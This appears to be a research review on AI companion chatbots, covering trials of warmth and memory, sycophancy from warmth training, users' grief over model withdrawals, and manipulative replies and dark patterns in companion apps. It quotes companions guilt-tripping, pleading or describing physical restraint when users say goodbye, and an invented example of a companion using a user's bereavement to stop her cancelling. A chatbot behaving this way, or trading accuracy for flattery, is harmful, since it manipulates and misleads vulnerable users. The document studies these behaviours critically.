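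People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy conversations helped somewhat and the emotional ones made no difference, so the researchers describe a possible opportunity cost rather than direct harm. This reading again depends on comparing two groups that were not formed by random assignment, and neither study randomly assigned anyone to use no chatbot.

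### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure something gives, and "wanting", the pull towards it. The two usually go together, but the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that in addiction wanting can grow while liking does not. A smoker, for example, may crave the tenth cigarette of the day but barely enjoy it.

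In the trial, the researchers measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants found the chatbot each day, and wanting by their separation distress each week. They estimated whether each measure rose or fell for each participant over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The group of concern is the 23% who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers describe this pattern as a signal of dependency forming, but it is far from a diagnosis. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly. Sadness at an ending is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can be sorry to finish a novel without feeling driven to read another.

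The 23% also includes everyone in the month-long study, whichever chatbot they had. Compared with the cool setting, the warm setting multiplied the odds of this pattern by 1.28 (the odds ratio). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

They then converted this into a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 21% of people with a cool chatbot show the pattern. With a warm chatbot, the share would be:

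odds with a cool chatbot: 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266

odds with a warm chatbot: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340

share with a warm chatbot: 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 0.254, or about 25%

The difference is 4.4 percentage points, so for about every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, one more would show the pattern. About five of the 23 would have shown it even with the cool one.

This figure is quite uncertain. The researchers tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025. A conventional test for a difference in either direction would have given 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. A rough calculation from the reported p-value gives a range of almost zero to 9 percentage points for the true difference.

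The evidence is stronger for warmth combined with emotional conversation, which is closer to how people use companions. People given this combination were more likely to show rising wanting and falling liking than people who discussed policy with a cool chatbot (odds ratio 1.70). The number needed to harm was 11, where "harm" means only this pattern. The trial did not establish that people who showed it slept less, saw fewer friends or were worse off in any other way.

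### Whether vulnerable adults responded differently

The sample mirrored the general population, so the findings provide little evidence about people in an acute crisis. Kirk and colleagues did analyse vulnerable groups within the sample and concluded that they were more susceptible overall. After correction for multiple testing, 33 of 34 main effects remained significant, but none of the 104 interactions did. Interaction tests show, for instance, whether warmth affected one group more than another. Vulnerable participants thus seemed more susceptible whatever kind of chatbot they had, with no sign that warmth in particular affected them more than other participants.

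Both parts of that result warrant caution. People who are struggling may feel sadder about endings of any kind. Interaction tests need much larger samples than tests of an overall effect, and correcting for 104 of them makes it easy to miss a moderate difference.

Even if warmth multiplies the odds of dependency equally for everyone, it could still affect more people in a vulnerable group. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of a group would show the dependency pattern with a cool chatbot. An odds ratio of 1.28 would raise that share to 46%, or one additional person in about 17 instead of one in 23.

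The trial also leaves open whether attached users are easier to influence. The researchers collected data on whether the chatbots changed participants' moral judgements and charitable donations, but reserved those results for a separate paper. The closest evidence from the trial is that participants' beliefs about AI consciousness shifted after a month of warm conversation, but not after a single session.

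### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Growing attached to a chatbot is riskier if warmth makes the chatbot less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it does in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to sound warmer and checked their answers to factual questions.

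The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces the instructions, which were to validate the user's feelings, say "we" and write as if to a trusted friend, while leaving every fact unchanged. The researchers then trained the five models on the rewritten responses. Warmth here has a narrower meaning than in Kirk and colleagues' trial, since it concerns tone more than a bond.

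The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a public summary of the research, gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models correctly dismiss the idea, but a warmer model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

Ibrahim and colleagues asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They asked each question in several forms, sometimes adding a sentence about the user's feelings or a wrong answer that the user believed. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, averaged across models and topics.

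| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task, so an average increase of 7.4 percentage points is substantial. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average in its own results, so the average is the safer figure to quote.

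Any extra training might make a model worse, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and one did somewhat better, which points to warmth as the cause. The warm models gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

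When GPT-4o rewrote the messages, it may have softened some facts along with the tone, in which case the models would have learned from slightly worse answers. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would catch frequent errors but could miss occasional ones.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, and they refused harmful requests just as often. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that steering within the trial's range left most test scores within 2% to 5% of normal, even though sycophancy rose sharply. The two studies' findings are therefore more alike on sycophancy than on accuracy. A warm model may retain its knowledge but still answer wrongly when the right answer would contradict or disappoint someone.

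Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to be less accurate when they are warm from human writing, in which kindness often comes with white lies, or from raters who prefer a comforting answer to a correct one. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and they changed the paper's title accordingly, from warmth "makes" models less reliable in the 2025 version to warmth "can reduce accuracy" in the final one. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but did not test this.

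The result for sadness is the most relevant to adults in distress, but no sad people took part. The researchers added short handwritten statements, such as one about feeling down lately, to questions from existing tests. They acknowledge that real users may seldom combine a personal disclosure with a factual question. Someone who mentions a low mood while asking, for example, whether it is safe to stop a medicine would be relying on the chatbot to answer the kind of message in which warmth reduced accuracy the most.

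## How persistent personas and memory sustain a relationship

A companion can show warmth in a single reply, but to sustain a relationship it must also seem like the same character each day and remember what the user has told it. Early users valued this. In Ta, Griffith and colleagues' *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (2020), a study of Replika reviews, one reviewer wrote that the app "actually pays attention, listens, remembers and responds back".

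A language model produces each reply from the text the app sends it at that moment, and a conversation does not normally change the model. To sustain a relationship, the app therefore has to supply the persona and the shared history again with every message.

### How an app supplies a character and a past

Suppose that Ruth, an invented user, tells her companion Sam in March that her father has died and that she had not visited him for weeks. A typical system would work as follows:

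1. The developer or the user writes persona instructions, which set Sam's name, manner, backstory and relationship to Ruth. The app places them at the start of every prompt.
2. After the conversation, a language model condenses it into stored notes, such as "Ruth's father died in March. They used to go fishing. She feels guilty about not visiting."
3. When Ruth writes again in June, the app searches for relevant notes. A common method turns her message and each note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the message.
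4. The app joins the persona instructions, the chosen notes, the recent messages and Ruth's new message into one long text. The model reads this text and writes Sam's reply.

Simpler systems summarise past conversations instead of searching them. In the month-long trial that tested warmth, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation and combined the daily summaries each week. The researchers added the results to the chatbot's standing instructions. The summaries covered facts about the participant, preferences, emotions, earlier advice and anything the chatbot had said about itself. A chatbot that makes up a seaside childhood on Monday can therefore mention it again on Thursday, which adds detail to its persona without anyone having to write it.

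A companion's persona also depends on the underlying model. A different model given the same instructions and notes may joke less or comfort people differently, so a companion can seem to change overnight even though its memory is intact.

### Three uses of the same memory

In June, Ruth writes that she is dreading Sunday. Because the prompt includes the note about her father, Sam can recognise that Sunday is Father's Day and ask whether she wants to talk about him. Ruth doesn't have to explain his death again, which may be a relief if her friends have stopped asking.

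A week later she writes cheerfully that she is going fishing with a colleague. The search finds the same note because it mentions fishing. Sam then remarks on how painful the trip must be without her father. The method finds notes related to her message but cannot detect whether she wants a reminder.

Then Ruth mentions cancelling her subscription. Sam answers that she has already lost her father this year and doesn't have to lose Sam too. Any companion could plead with her to stay, but the stored note lets Sam use her grief to persuade her.

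Users probably give companions plenty of personal material. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68.2 out of 100 on average, well above the other signs of attachment. Warm chatbots raised this rating slightly.

### Why attachment depends on continuity

Attachment theory helps explain why people care whether a companion stays the same. John Bowlby developed it to describe infants' bonds with their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to adults. According to the theory, stress makes people seek out someone they have come to see as reliable through past experience. They have no such history with a stranger, even one who says the same comforting things.

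De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of AI companions show all four established markers of attachment. The evidence is much stronger for some markers than for others.

People first seek closeness to an attachment figure. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily, and some kept it open while they worked. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 101 users from Replika's Reddit communities. They felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but not closer than to a close family member. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. The Replika users felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have been more withdrawn than most people.

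The second marker is separation distress, meaning sadness or longing when the figure is absent or lost. Most of the evidence comes from how users reacted when companies altered their companions.

An attachment figure is also a safe haven, a source of comfort in bad moments. In experiments that De Freitas cites, talking to a companion temporarily eased loneliness, more than journaling or watching YouTube did. Another study found that texting a randomly chosen human peer helped more.

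The last marker is a secure base, the confidence to explore and act independently that comes from having someone to return to. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion felt more connected to their university, and a survey in which 18% of teenagers used companions to practise social interaction. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for this marker is the most tentative. The teenagers' answers show what they used companions for, not whether this made them more confident, and are weak evidence about adults. If a companion doesn't provide a secure base, it could comfort someone and hurt them when it disappeared, but not help them do more in the rest of their life.

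A companion's consistent character may matter even more than its memory. De Freitas and colleagues draw on research in which people judged that changes in someone's morality or personality disrupt identity more than changes in memory do. If people judge chatbots similarly, a companion that remembered everything but turned cold would seem like someone else. De Freitas also suggests that abrupt updates could make users anxious about the bond, much as an inconsistent caregiver can.

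### What memory added in a controlled trial

Writers on AI companions often assume that memory deepens attachment and therefore increases influence. Kirk and colleagues tested whether memory deepens attachment by randomly giving about half of their participants a chatbot with memory.

Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot had memory. Those who used the version with memory gave an average of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for the others. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, on their emotional or social health, or on most measures of attachment. It did move people about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, roughly a fifth of the effect of warmth, and it raised their ratings of how conscious AI seemed by 4.5 points.

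A chatbot's warmth partly substituted for memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm one rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cool one did. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion of personalisation may explain why real memory added so little.

Four weeks may also be too short. The conversations total at most 3 hours 20 minutes, which does not create much shared history. Half of the participants discussed UK policy, where personal memories are less useful. The trial is good evidence about the first month of an ordinary memory feature, but not about what happens when a companion recalls a death from two years ago.

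Impressions of a chatbot can form quickly. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used companions talk to a plain study chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their perceptions of it were converging with those of their own companions. However, these people brought habits from an existing relationship, and perceptions of a chatbot can settle long before someone comes to depend on it.

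The null results on attachment also don't rule out that memory increases a companion's influence. Sam's appeal to Ruth's bereavement could influence her even if memory had not made her fonder of Sam, and the chatbots in the trial made no such appeals. OpenAI has acknowledged that memory sometimes worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy. De Freitas predicts that personalisation would strengthen attachment and so make a companion's displays of distress more effective at keeping people in a conversation. An experiment could test this by randomly varying memory and displays of distress.

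In Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Attachment may therefore be easier to detect when users expect to lose a companion than during routine use.

### Two updates that users mourned

*Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), by De Freitas, Castelo and two colleagues, examines two cases where a company changed a chatbot that people were attached to. The researchers treated these changes as natural experiments and compared what users wrote on Reddit before and after each one.

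The first was at Replika. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without warning them. Companions that had previously flirted back now answered, "let's change the subject". The team's 2024 paper gives detailed figures from 12,793 posts written that January and February:

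| Reddit posts about Replika | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it barely changed over the same weeks of 2022, so a seasonal explanation is unlikely. But the people who post after an update are not the same as those who post in a quiet week, and many were angry about paying for a feature that had been removed. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, and in 40 of those the writer tied it to the total loss of their Replika.

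The second change was OpenAI's move from its GPT-4 models to GPT-5 in August 2025. De Freitas reports that both updates drew a backlash, but that Replika users expressed more sadness and poorer mental health, and wrote more often that their companion was gone altogether. On both platforms, people who wrote about the old chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health and pleaded for its return. This fits attachment theory, though people who were already struggling may also have been more likely to form such a bond.

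Surveys and experiments help separate grief from ordinary annoyance. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing their companion, a pet and several favourite products. The users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their Replika as at losing a favourite app (75 out of 100 for both). But they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than any of the products, though less than a pet (75). These scores are predictions by enthusiasts, whom the researchers recruited with help from Replika's chief executive.

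In an experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update to their app. The researchers randomly varied whether the companion became cold or stayed the same, and whether the company let users go back to the old version. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, rated out of 100.

| | No way back | Old version available |
|---|---|---|
| **Companion unchanged** | 8.5 | 16.2 |
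| **Companion turns cold** | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Making the companion colder was enough to cause a large rise in mourning, even though the scenario stated that it otherwise thought and acted as before. People's sense that the original companion was gone explained much of this effect. The option to return to the old version reduced mourning, but it remained well above the level for an unchanged companion. When nothing had changed, offering the old version made people more uneasy, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference.

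None of these studies singled out adults with a diagnosis or measured how isolated participants were. But Replika's typical users include people with few offline friends and people going through hard times, so the findings probably reflect vulnerable adults' experience better than findings from a general sample would, though they are still indirect evidence.

### The provider's power to alter or withdraw a companion

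A friend can also leave or change, but a provider can end or change thousands of relationships at once. Restoring erotic roleplay to existing Replika users in March 2023 was also the company's decision. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition relational precarity: people invest in a relationship whose survival depends on someone else's infrastructure.

One compilation lists 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven removed a service, character or model, while others cut chat time, memory or permitted topics. Safety or regulatory compliance was a reason in 15 cases and commercial trouble in 11. Companies gave users adequate notice in only 10 cases and practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in 8.

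Do and colleagues analysed seven million Reddit posts and comments to study 19 of the disruptions. They estimated how far expressions of distress departed from their earlier trend, using unrelated forums to account for wider events. The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These changes are small in absolute terms. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, about 1.1% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is also compatible with no change.

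Suicidal expression increased more when a disruption removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or intimate conversation. Loneliness rose more when companies gave no practical help. Stress tended to ease over the following two weeks. The figures are for forums rather than individuals, and software trained on ordinary posts could misclassify talk of a companion's "death" as suicidal language. Most disruptions were also listed partly because users had complained.

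Do and colleagues found no clear difference for disruptions that affected vulnerable groups. However, they had few such cases, and they counted a group as vulnerable only if its vulnerability was evident beforehand, as with minors or users of a mental health chatbot, so a lonely adult on a general app would not have counted. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, which discusses the withdrawal of AI mental health support, treats distress as an expected response for most people but warns of rare but more extreme risks such as delusional attachment.

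Understanding that a companion is software does not seem to prevent grief. When the companion app Soulmate closed with about a week's notice, the researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users. Many described the loss as a death, and many tried to rebuild their companion on another platform. In Scientific American, Banks summarises their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

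Users cannot always rebuild a companion. At least two Chinese platforms removed user-made humanlike characters on July 15, 2026, the day national rules on such services took effect. 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), describes a restaurant owner who told her companion to wait for her to come home for dinner and got an error message in reply. A graduate student could not transfer her chat history because another user had created her companion's character.

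### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, this time giving two weeks' notice.

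OpenAI explained GPT-4o's retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more warmth and more control over tone. The percentage probably understates demand, because it seems to include free users, who could not select GPT-4o. Even so, 0.1% of several hundred million users is several hundred thousand people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also removed GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

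凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes users still campaigning on X to bring GPT-4o back eight months after its removal. The campaign shows that some attachments lasted, but not how many people grieved or whether their health suffered.

People with some technical skill could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a web-marketing article, reports that this access will end on January 14, 2027. One campaigner has asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that people could run it themselves. OpenAI could then no longer take the companion away, but it also could not fix problems such as the sycophancy it had already had to correct once.

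## Messages and app features that delay leaving or encourage spending

AI companion products can make it harder for users to stop for the night, or for good. The companion's reply to "goodnight" may delay them, or the app's rewards, notifications and subscription screens may. Researchers call these messages and features dark patterns, meaning that they alter people's choices or information to benefit the designer at the expense of people's welfare.

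### How often people say goodbye

Most people leave a website by closing it, but some chatbot users say goodbye first, which gives the software a chance to respond. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of real conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the early chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellbeing companion Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier study of loneliness.

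The share of conversations containing a goodbye rose above half among the longest ones. The researchers infer that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, but they searched each conversation in full, and a longer one has more chances to contain a matching phrase. The data did not include Replika or Character.AI, so the rate on the largest companion apps could differ.

### How six apps answered a goodbye

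De Freitas and colleagues then tested how companions reply to a farewell. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps. Two coders independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they rarely disagreed.

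PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies to farewells, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The average for these five apps is 37.4%, which replaces the 43% in an early draft. It excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies. Including Flourish, the rate across all 1,200 farewells is 31%. The companions' replies were real but the farewells were not, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

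The coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one.

| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
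| Hinting at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Describing physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3% |

Flourish is good evidence that developers can make an AI companion that doesn't use these tactics to keep people from leaving. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium add-ons when the researchers tested it. The audit can't show which of these differences mattered, or whether Flourish's developers simply gave their model better instructions.

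Chai's result is more surprising because the company used a reward model to lengthen conversations, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five that used the tactics. Training for engagement evidently doesn't always produce messages that discourage users from leaving, and such messages may have other causes.

### What "up to 14 times" measures

Three experiments tested how people respond to such replies. Their final samples total 3,458 US adults, although the abstract gives 3,300. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion that De Freitas and colleagues had built on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. The researchers did not test another tactic from the audit, ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

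The table shows the averages for each reply. Its last column comes from the third experiment, in which 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Jessie's reply | Messages after the goodbye | Seconds after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
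| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Leaving hurts the companion | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The widely repeated claim that manipulative goodbyes raise engagement "up to 14 times" refers only to the number of messages, and only to the most effective tactic. In that condition Jessie said, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People then sent an average of 3.60 messages, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The difference of 3.37 is a little over 14 times the neutral average. The ratio is so large mainly because at least three-quarters of the people who received a neutral goodbye sent nothing more.

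The hook added about three messages of roughly five words each and 82 seconds of use. That is trivial on one evening. If it worked every night for a year, it would add about eight hours, but people would probably tire of it long before then.

All five tactics increased messages, words and time. But nobody in the experiment had decided to leave. Participants said goodbye on the software's instructions, which also allowed them to keep chatting for as long as they wanted. Someone who needs to sleep or collect a child from school might ignore such a tactic, or might lose more than 82 seconds to it.

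The second experiment used a nationally representative sample of 1,160 people and compared the same hook with a neutral goodbye after either five or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook was about equally effective after both. It evidently works without a relationship between the user and the companion, so these results are little evidence of how it affects users who have one.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

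De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they felt just after Jessie's reply, and tested statistically which feelings accounted for the extra use. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests they sent brief retorts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. In the second experiment, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged.

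The evidence that the replies caused extra use is stronger than the evidence about why they did. The researchers randomly assigned the replies, but they measured feelings by asking participants to recall them after the chat. Someone who had stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" might well conclude afterwards that they had been curious, even if that was not why they stayed.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. About 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. Many were courteous even after Jessie described grabbing them by the arm, and one offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Much of the measured engagement therefore consisted of people trying to leave without being rude. The questionnaire didn't cover politeness, so the statistical analysis can't show how much of the effect politeness explains.

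### Which tactics put people off

In the third experiment, pleading and restraint raised people's intention to quit by 24 and 28 points respectively. Both tactics also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think that its maker deserved a lawsuit. The experiment did not measure trust directly, but participants rated every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

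The "one more thing" hook had no such drawback. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. Participants in the experiment did rate the hook as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they didn't hold this against the company. Awareness may still offer some protection. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary for a later talk, reports that curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they perceived manipulative intent.

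These ratings all concern a single exchange with an imaginary app, and people often keep using products that annoy them. If the pattern holds in real use, though, a developer who compared farewell messages by how long users stayed and how many later quit would have an incentive to drop the pleading and keep the hook, which held people longest.

### Caregiving capture

A companion that says "I need you" may affect a long-standing user differently from someone who started using it 15 minutes ago. De Freitas proposes an explanation he calls caregiving-system capture. In attachment theory, people are motivated both to seek comfort and to give it when someone else seems distressed. A companion that simulates loneliness or fear could engage both motives. A user who logs off would then lose a source of comfort and also feel they were abandoning someone in need.

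The idea that machines can prompt people to care for them predates language models. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that people are ready to nurture such objects even when they know the machine understands nothing.

The audit shows that companion apps simulate distress. The idea that this keeps people using the apps by making them want to care for the companion is still a theory, and experiments so far give it little support. The message "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" produced the smallest increase in use, and guilt did not explain the increase. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter little after such brief contact with the companion, so this result is only weak evidence against the theory.

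Two predictions would test it properly:

1. Stronger attachment should make a companion's displays of distress more effective at delaying departure, whether the attachment comes from personalisation, repeated conversation or mutual self-disclosure.
2. Feeling responsible for the companion, or guilty about leaving it, should help to explain why some users replace human contact with a chatbot, even after researchers account for the comfort they get from it.

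The second prediction distinguishes this theory from the simpler idea that people see less of their friends because a chatbot already meets their need for company. They might instead be giving the companion attention that would otherwise go to a friend or a sick neighbour.

De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible because they have fewer others to look after. This is plausible but untested. Such people might also value being needed by a companion, and a study would have to separate that benefit from the difficulty of logging off.

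### A walk-through of five companion apps

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined whole companion apps, not only the conversations. They listed more than 130 apps, kept those that focused on simulating a relationship with a customisable character, and chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

A researcher used each app in three scripted rounds and recorded the screen. The first round covered creating an account and a character, and the second covered everything available before payment. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The whole team annotated the recordings from the first round. For the second and third rounds, two researchers independently annotated each app's recordings, then compared their annotations.

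They recorded 276 instances of dark patterns:

| App | Misleading, unclear or missing information | Restricted or slanted choices | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| **All five** | **87** | **100** | **89** | **276** |

The totals don't reliably show which app is worst, because an app with more screens has more to annotate and a tiny "X" button counts as much as a misleading price. They also depend on the judgement of the annotators, who disagreed about 12% of the "other" cases, often over whether an ordinary sales technique had become manipulative.

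Many of the patterns also appear on shopping sites and in mobile games. Just over half of the slanted choices presented the options unequally, such as with a large "subscribe" button beside a small "X" for declining. Several apps did not explain what a subscription included, and HiWaifu played a full-screen video advert every time the user opened a chat.

Some apps used the user's relationship with the companion to encourage spending. Paradot told the user that it was creating memories, then advertised an upgrade when the user tapped to see them. Replika placed the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens, and the avatar expressed pleasure when the user bought something for it.

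### Levels, currency and notifications

Replika, Linky and Paradot assign levels to the user's relationship with the character. Certain actions move the user up a level, which can unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Paradot awards "relationship points" towards the next level. Games have long used levels to keep people playing, but in these apps a user who stops risks leaving a friendship or romance unfinished.

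All five apps sell their own currency, which users spend on clothes for the character or on more AI-generated content. Paying in app currency makes it harder for users to track how much real money they are spending, and a leftover balance gives them a reason to return. Linky also has games in which users spend currency to draw random cards of varying rarity. Rauh and colleagues describe these games as explicit gambling mechanisms.

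Three of the apps (Replika, Linky and Paradot) give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky displayed this reward on its subscription screen, so anyone who collected it also saw the subscription offer. Linky and Paradot also give currency to users who switch on notifications. Linky then sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to stop them. It was often unclear whether a notification came from a person or an AI character.

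### Cancelling a subscription

The four apps other than Nomi gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe. The researchers also told each companion that they were going to cancel and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats. HiWaifu's gave a slightly guilt-inducing answer but walked away. Paradot's sent only a picture of a blank face.

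Nomi gave clearer information, but its character still pleaded, which shows why interface tricks and conversational ones need separate checks. An unclear cancellation page is much the same for every user, so a screenshot can document it. A companion's reply may differ each time, and one bad answer shows only that such a reply is possible. Rauh and colleagues sent each companion a single message of this kind and do not present the answers as a test of the underlying models. The farewell audit, with 200 replies per app, shows much better how often a companion pleads.

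### Role-play, imitation and intent

Companies have a reasonable defence of some of these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the auditors picked popular characters at random, and some characters are meant to be possessive. Linky has a category for obsessive lovers. A user immersed in a story with a jealous character may enjoy it when he grabs her arm to stop her leaving. People also say "leaving already?" to their friends, and a language model trained on human dialogue could learn the phrase without instruction from its developer. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training for engagement, developers' prompts or something else.

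This is a good answer to the accusation that a company planned the behaviour, but a dark pattern doesn't have to be planned. Rauh and colleagues use an established definition that covers harmful designs whatever the designer intended. This is more practical than requiring proof of intent, because outside researchers can measure whether a reply makes people stay longer, but can rarely see the company's training data or internal discussions.

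A definition based on effects still requires evidence that the user is worse off. It would exclude the vampire scene if the woman wanted it and could leave easily, but it might include the same words sent to someone who had asked the companion to stop. The farewell experiments showed that users delayed leaving and that enjoyment didn't explain the delay, but they did not measure lost sleep, regret or wellbeing. Anyone setting a legal limit on these tactics would have to judge whether an unwanted minute and a half is enough to count as harm.

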